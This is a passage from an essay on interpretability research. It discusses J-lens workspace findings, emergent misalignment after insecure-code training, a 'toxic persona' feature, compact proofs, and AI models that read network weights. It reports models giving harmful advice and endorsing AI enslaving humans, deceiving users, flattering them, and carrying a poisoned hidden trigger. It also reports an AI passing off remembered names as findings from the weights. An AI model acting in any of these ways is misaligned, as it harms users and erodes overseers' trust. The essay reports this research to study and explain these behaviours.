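Neel Nanda, who contributed to the same collection of commentaries, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, whereas the original experiments used Anthropic's own models. He thinks the evidence for a shared working memory is compelling, but says the J-lens finds a model's variables and reveals little about how the model computes them. An account of the circuits that compute these variables is still missing, but nothing about the workspace prevents researchers from supplying one.

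A holist can point out that even the stronger exchange failed in 91 of 192 trials, and that Gurnee and colleagues don't know what lets a concept into the J-space or how to predict which tasks will use it. They suspect that some failures occur because the tool has directions only for single tokens, while the model may represent a number or a phrase in some other way. If so, better directions should raise the success rate. The holist's explanation would become more plausible if they didn't.

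Gurnee and colleagues also found a sudden change inside the model. They mixed the input for one country with the input for another and gradually varied the proportions. In the early layers the activations followed the mixture smoothly, but from a little over a third of the way through the model they settled close to those for one country or the other. This resembles Dehaene's theory, in which a stimulus enters human consciousness abruptly. But abruptness doesn't rule out an explanation by parts, either here or for abilities that appear at a certain size. Even a single neuron can turn a gradual change in its input into a sudden change in its output if its activation function is steep enough.

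### When narrow training changes everything

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported a more troubling surprise, which researchers at first could not explain in terms of the model's parts. After GPT-4o was trained to write code with security flaws without telling the user, it began to give harmful advice and to say that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. This broad change didn't occur when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class.

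The natural description is of the model as a whole. It seems to have taken on a malicious character, and the bad code is just one expression of it. If a different set of internal changes had caused each bad answer, that description might have been the only useful one.

OpenAI researchers looked for those changes in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after such training, and found several features related to badly behaved characters. They called the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the retrained model reduced them. Its activity could also help predict whether a model would become misaligned.

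The two accounts are compatible. The description "it has taken on a malicious character" predicts that unrelated answers will also be bad, and the feature identifies something in the activations that researchers can measure and change to affect those answers. These interventions are better evidence for the feature's role than its name is. The explanation by parts is still incomplete, because it doesn't trace the steps from the feature to a particular piece of bad advice, and it depends on a dictionary that could have divided the activations differently.

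Gurnee and colleagues measured how much a list of directions can explain in a related case. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical reflections. It also became more honest on tasks where nobody interrupted it. Some J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection had become more active, so they removed those directions and tested both the original and the retrained model. Lower scores mean less dishonesty.

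| | Admitting to a made-up software bug | Resisting a hidden instruction to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Retrained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Retrained model, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the 176 directions shrank the difference between the models from 0.18 to 0.03, so those directions account for most of what training achieved. On the second, removing the 63 directions shrank the difference only from 0.33 to 0.25, because it made the original model more deceptive too. Most of the improvement on that test came from something else, perhaps directions for words that weren't on the researchers' list or changes that the J-lens doesn't detect. A holist would predict that much of the improvement will remain however many words researchers add to the list, and researchers could test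 this by adding more.

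## Can a person understand the explanation once it is found?

A longer list of directions might account for more of what training changed in Haiku 4.5, but it would be harder to follow. Some researchers expect any accurate explanation of a large network to be too long for anyone to understand.

### The compression argument

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can learn to understand this code. But the trained network consists of millions of weights, and the two researchers know nobody who feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

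They think that a meaningful understanding has to be compact, at least for people, and that a network that performs well in a complicated world can't be described compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have long written instruction books about it. Any small set leaves out many rules that would improve a player's game.

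How much the first few rules cover depends on how quickly the rules become less important. Suppose a task needs a million rules. If each rule matters half as much as the one before, the first ten cover 99.9 percent of what the whole list achieves. If instead the hundredth rule matters a hundredth as much as the first, the thousandth a thousandth as much, and so on, the first 100 rules cover only 36 percent and the first 10,000 cover 68 percent.

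Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to resemble the slowly shrinking list, because much of what people know about objects is arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and a famous song features red ones. No one could work these facts out from a principle. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend explaining a network by its architecture, its objective, its learning rule and the source of its data, all of which people can state briefly.

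The data themselves are not short, though. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether a description of how vision works would have to include all of ImageNet, the large collection of photographs used to train many image models. Lillicrap and Kording accept that the data can't be compressed, so only the recipe is short. The recipe helps engineers build a better network, but it is little help in predicting what a particular network will do. Betley and colleagues chose the insecure code on which they trained GPT-4o, but they were still surprised when it gave malicious answers about other subjects.

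The argument also doesn't cover every network. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes one that learned to judge depth from pairs of images, as people do with two eyes. Researchers traced its weights and found that it worked mainly by suppressing wrong matches between the two images, rather than by finding the right ones. That description is short and informative, and the network that adds by rotation has one too. Lillicrap and Kording allow that such descriptions can exist when the task itself is simple.

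Even a long description may be usable if people need only a little of it at a time. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed used, on average, about 2 percent of its working parts for each token. Someone explaining a single answer could look up just the relevant parts. This approach doesn't help with questions about every possible input, such as whether a model will ever deceive its users.

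### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory takes up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They argue that if an explanation that short existed, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller.

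It is unreasonable to require that an explanation of a network fit in one paragraph, since nobody could explain an operating system that briefly either. A network's size also doesn't determine how long its explanation must be. For example, a few lines of trigonometry describe what hundreds of neurons do in the modular-addition network. Engineers could replace that network with a much smaller program, but that is no reason to doubt the explanation.

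Their point about rare cases is stronger. A summary keeps the main patterns and drops the exceptions, where risks often arise. An explanation that correctly predicted a model's behaviour on 99.9 percent of ten million requests would still be wrong about 10,000.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task, but those neurons performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Since the essay appeared, AI agents have begun describing neurons in bulk, which has reduced the labour but hasn't removed the worry about exceptions.

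They would rather start from high-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. They recommend representation engineering, which they have used themselves. But Lillicrap and Kording reject this kind of analogy. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, so temperature and pressure summarise them well, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything the animal has experienced. If the same holds for artificial neurons, a high-level summary will lose the exceptions just as a summary of circuits does. The summary may still be good enough for control, because adding a direction for honesty to a model's activations can make the model more honest on average even if nobody knows where the method fails.

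The essay responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes that interpretability will eventually work like an MRI scan for AI. He also mentions that models predict DNA and protein sequences from patterns biologists often can't understand, and that studying the models can help biologists see those patterns. Exceptions matter less for this use, because an explanation that showed biologists one new regularity would be worth having even if it left most of the model unexplained.

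### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers usually judge for themselves whether they have understood something. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to measure understanding by how much an explanation shortens a mathematical proof about the network.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. They then sought to prove that a given model is right on at least a certain share of all possible lists. Running the model on all 64⁴ lists (about 16.8 million) proves this without requiring any understanding of how the model works.

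The researchers found that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 therefore gets about 53 percent of the attention and the three 49s share the rest, so 50 wins narrowly.

This knowledge lets a proof skip most of the lists. The head mixes what it copies from each position, and a mixture of wrong numbers can't push the model's output toward a wrong answer more than the worst of them would alone. The list 12, 40, 7, 25 therefore needs no separate check if the model gives the correct answer for lists such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25, which contain only one number besides the largest and the last. Shorter proofs also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and replace the full table of attention scores with a simple approximation.

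| What the proof uses | Share of lists guaranteed | Arithmetic steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| The division into attending, copying and a direct path | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| The fuller account, with approximations | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The guarantee becomes weaker because the proof has to assume that whatever Gross and colleagues hadn't explained does as much harm as possible. They couldn't replace it with averages, as in mean ablation. A vague or mistaken account therefore can't produce a guarantee that is too high. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantees were better for models whose attention scores were closer to the approximation.

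The main obstacle was small errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately, every error was small, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. Suppose each of a network's ten layers could triple an error but in fact leaves it the same size. An error of 0.01 stays at 0.01, but a proof that doesn't account for why the error stays the same has to allow for an error of about 590.

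Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. Researchers could confirm this by calculation and still never have an explanation that a person could follow. This lack of a short reason differs from what holists have in mind, because the leftover errors have no organisation at any level. But it does limit what a short explanation can guarantee, and larger networks have many more places for errors to combine.

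The length of a proof is also an imperfect measure of what people understand. "It copies the number it attends to" is easy to grasp, yet the researchers couldn't shorten the copying part of the proof without losing the guarantee, because they didn't know how the matrices do the copying. No one could follow two million arithmetic steps either, so a person follows the general argument and leaves the steps to a computer. Proof length therefore measures how much checking an explanation saves.

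### Is a patchwork enough?

Most explanations of large models cover one behaviour or one prompt. A person with a thousand of these explanations might still not understand the model. Many philosophers think understanding involves unification, in which a few principles account for many facts.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, asks whether networks understand the things they model, but his standard can also apply to people who study networks. He holds that understanding comes in degrees and requires a model that captures real regularities instead of memorising cases. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations. Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton understood more still because he could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

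Freeborn argues that trained networks understand some things, but usually in a fractured way. Their competence is spread over fragments that work locally, with few general principles connecting them. If he is right, a faithful explanation of such a network must also be fragmentary. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining several rules of thumb, so an explanation that described one elegant procedure would be more unified but less accurate.

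A patchwork of explanations can still unify to some extent if the same parts appear in many of them, whereas a thousand explanations with no parts in common would be closer to Brahe's tables. Suppose a model can recall five facts about the state that each of 500 cities is in, such as the state's capital and largest river. Linking each city directly to each fact would take 2,500 links. Linking each city to one of 50 states, and each state to its five facts, would take only 750. Someone who understands the state features can then explain thousands of answers, including ones that nobody has examined.

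Stable roles would therefore let local explanations combine into an understanding of the model. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with Dallas and Oakland suggests that some features are reusable in this way, though researchers haven't checked this for most circuits.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, and late that year it turned from seeking a complete understanding of models to narrower practical goals. Practical goals make methods easier to compare. Autoencoders and probes, for example, were scored on detecting harmful requests, and with such scores researchers find out quickly when a simpler method does better. A practical goal also determines how much detail an explanation needs. But success at chosen tasks gives little assurance about behaviour that nobody thought to test, and the desire for that assurance was a large part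 of the reason for seeking complete explanations. The team changed its goals based on a judgement about where effort is most useful, which doesn't show that complete explanations are impossible.

### AI systems as interpreters

An AI system might be able to understand an explanation that is too long for a person. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could read, repair and write the weights of other networks. They called this weight-space programming.

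Their most publicised result was a repair to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. According to a Russian news report, *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), Astra used Python to study the model's answers and traced the repetition to a direction in two of its layers. It changed 0.016 percent of the weights, and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The same approach did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself and whose ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause.

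The result for Gemma is consistent with holism but doesn't establish it, since a mistake can have many separate causes, or arise because the model never learned the method. Astra's failure to find a repair is also weak evidence that none exists. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several AI agents on 42 tasks of this kind and found that they couldn't yet tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

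Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated some of the MIT experiments at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra used no tools and no training to write a network that plays the video game Breakout. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then separately translated the weights into Python programs without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

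A person can read those programs, so here the machine's work does lead to human understanding. But Astra had built the network around a strategy with a few rules. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, the networks it built were right about 50 percent of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit scored 82 percent, and an ordinary trained network scored 97 percent. This fits the compression argument. Lillicrap and Kording had written that a useful language for describing trained networks would let people construct powerful ones without a learning procedure.

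Astra was less successful at reading trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained one to play Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits moles as they pop out of holes. Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. A person can also see the holes in a simple heat map of the input weights. In all ten runs of another test, Astra picked out a language model that the researchers had poisoned during training, but it never identified the bad behaviour or the phrase that triggered it.

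An AI interpreter may also fill gaps with what it already knows. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of an image classifier whose ten outputs he had put in an unusual order. Claude correctly found that four of the outputs belonged together. But it named them using the usual order of the classifier's well-known dataset, so all four names were wrong. For example, it called the output for aeroplanes "bird". A reader of the answer couldn't have told that the grouping came from the weights while the names came from memory.

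Tools seem to help. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that in the MIT experiments Astra failed in all four attempts to identify a sycophantic model (one trained to flatter its users) from the weights alone. When it could also inspect the models' attention, it succeeded with all three pairs it saw.

Lillicrap and Kording suggested in 2019 that future AI systems might understand networks that people never could. If such a system gave an account with millions of parts, and that account consistently predicted the results of untried ablations, this would be strong evidence that the parts have stable roles and together reproduce the behaviour. People could rely on the account as they rely on a tested instrument, but they wouldn't understand the network, and they would be depending on a second network that they don't understand either. Goworek and colleagues already face a small version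 of this problem, since Opus 5.5 and Astra wrote most of the code for their study of those same models, and nobody has independently reviewed it. Planted faults, like the one in the poisoned language model, offer some protection because researchers know the right answer in advance.
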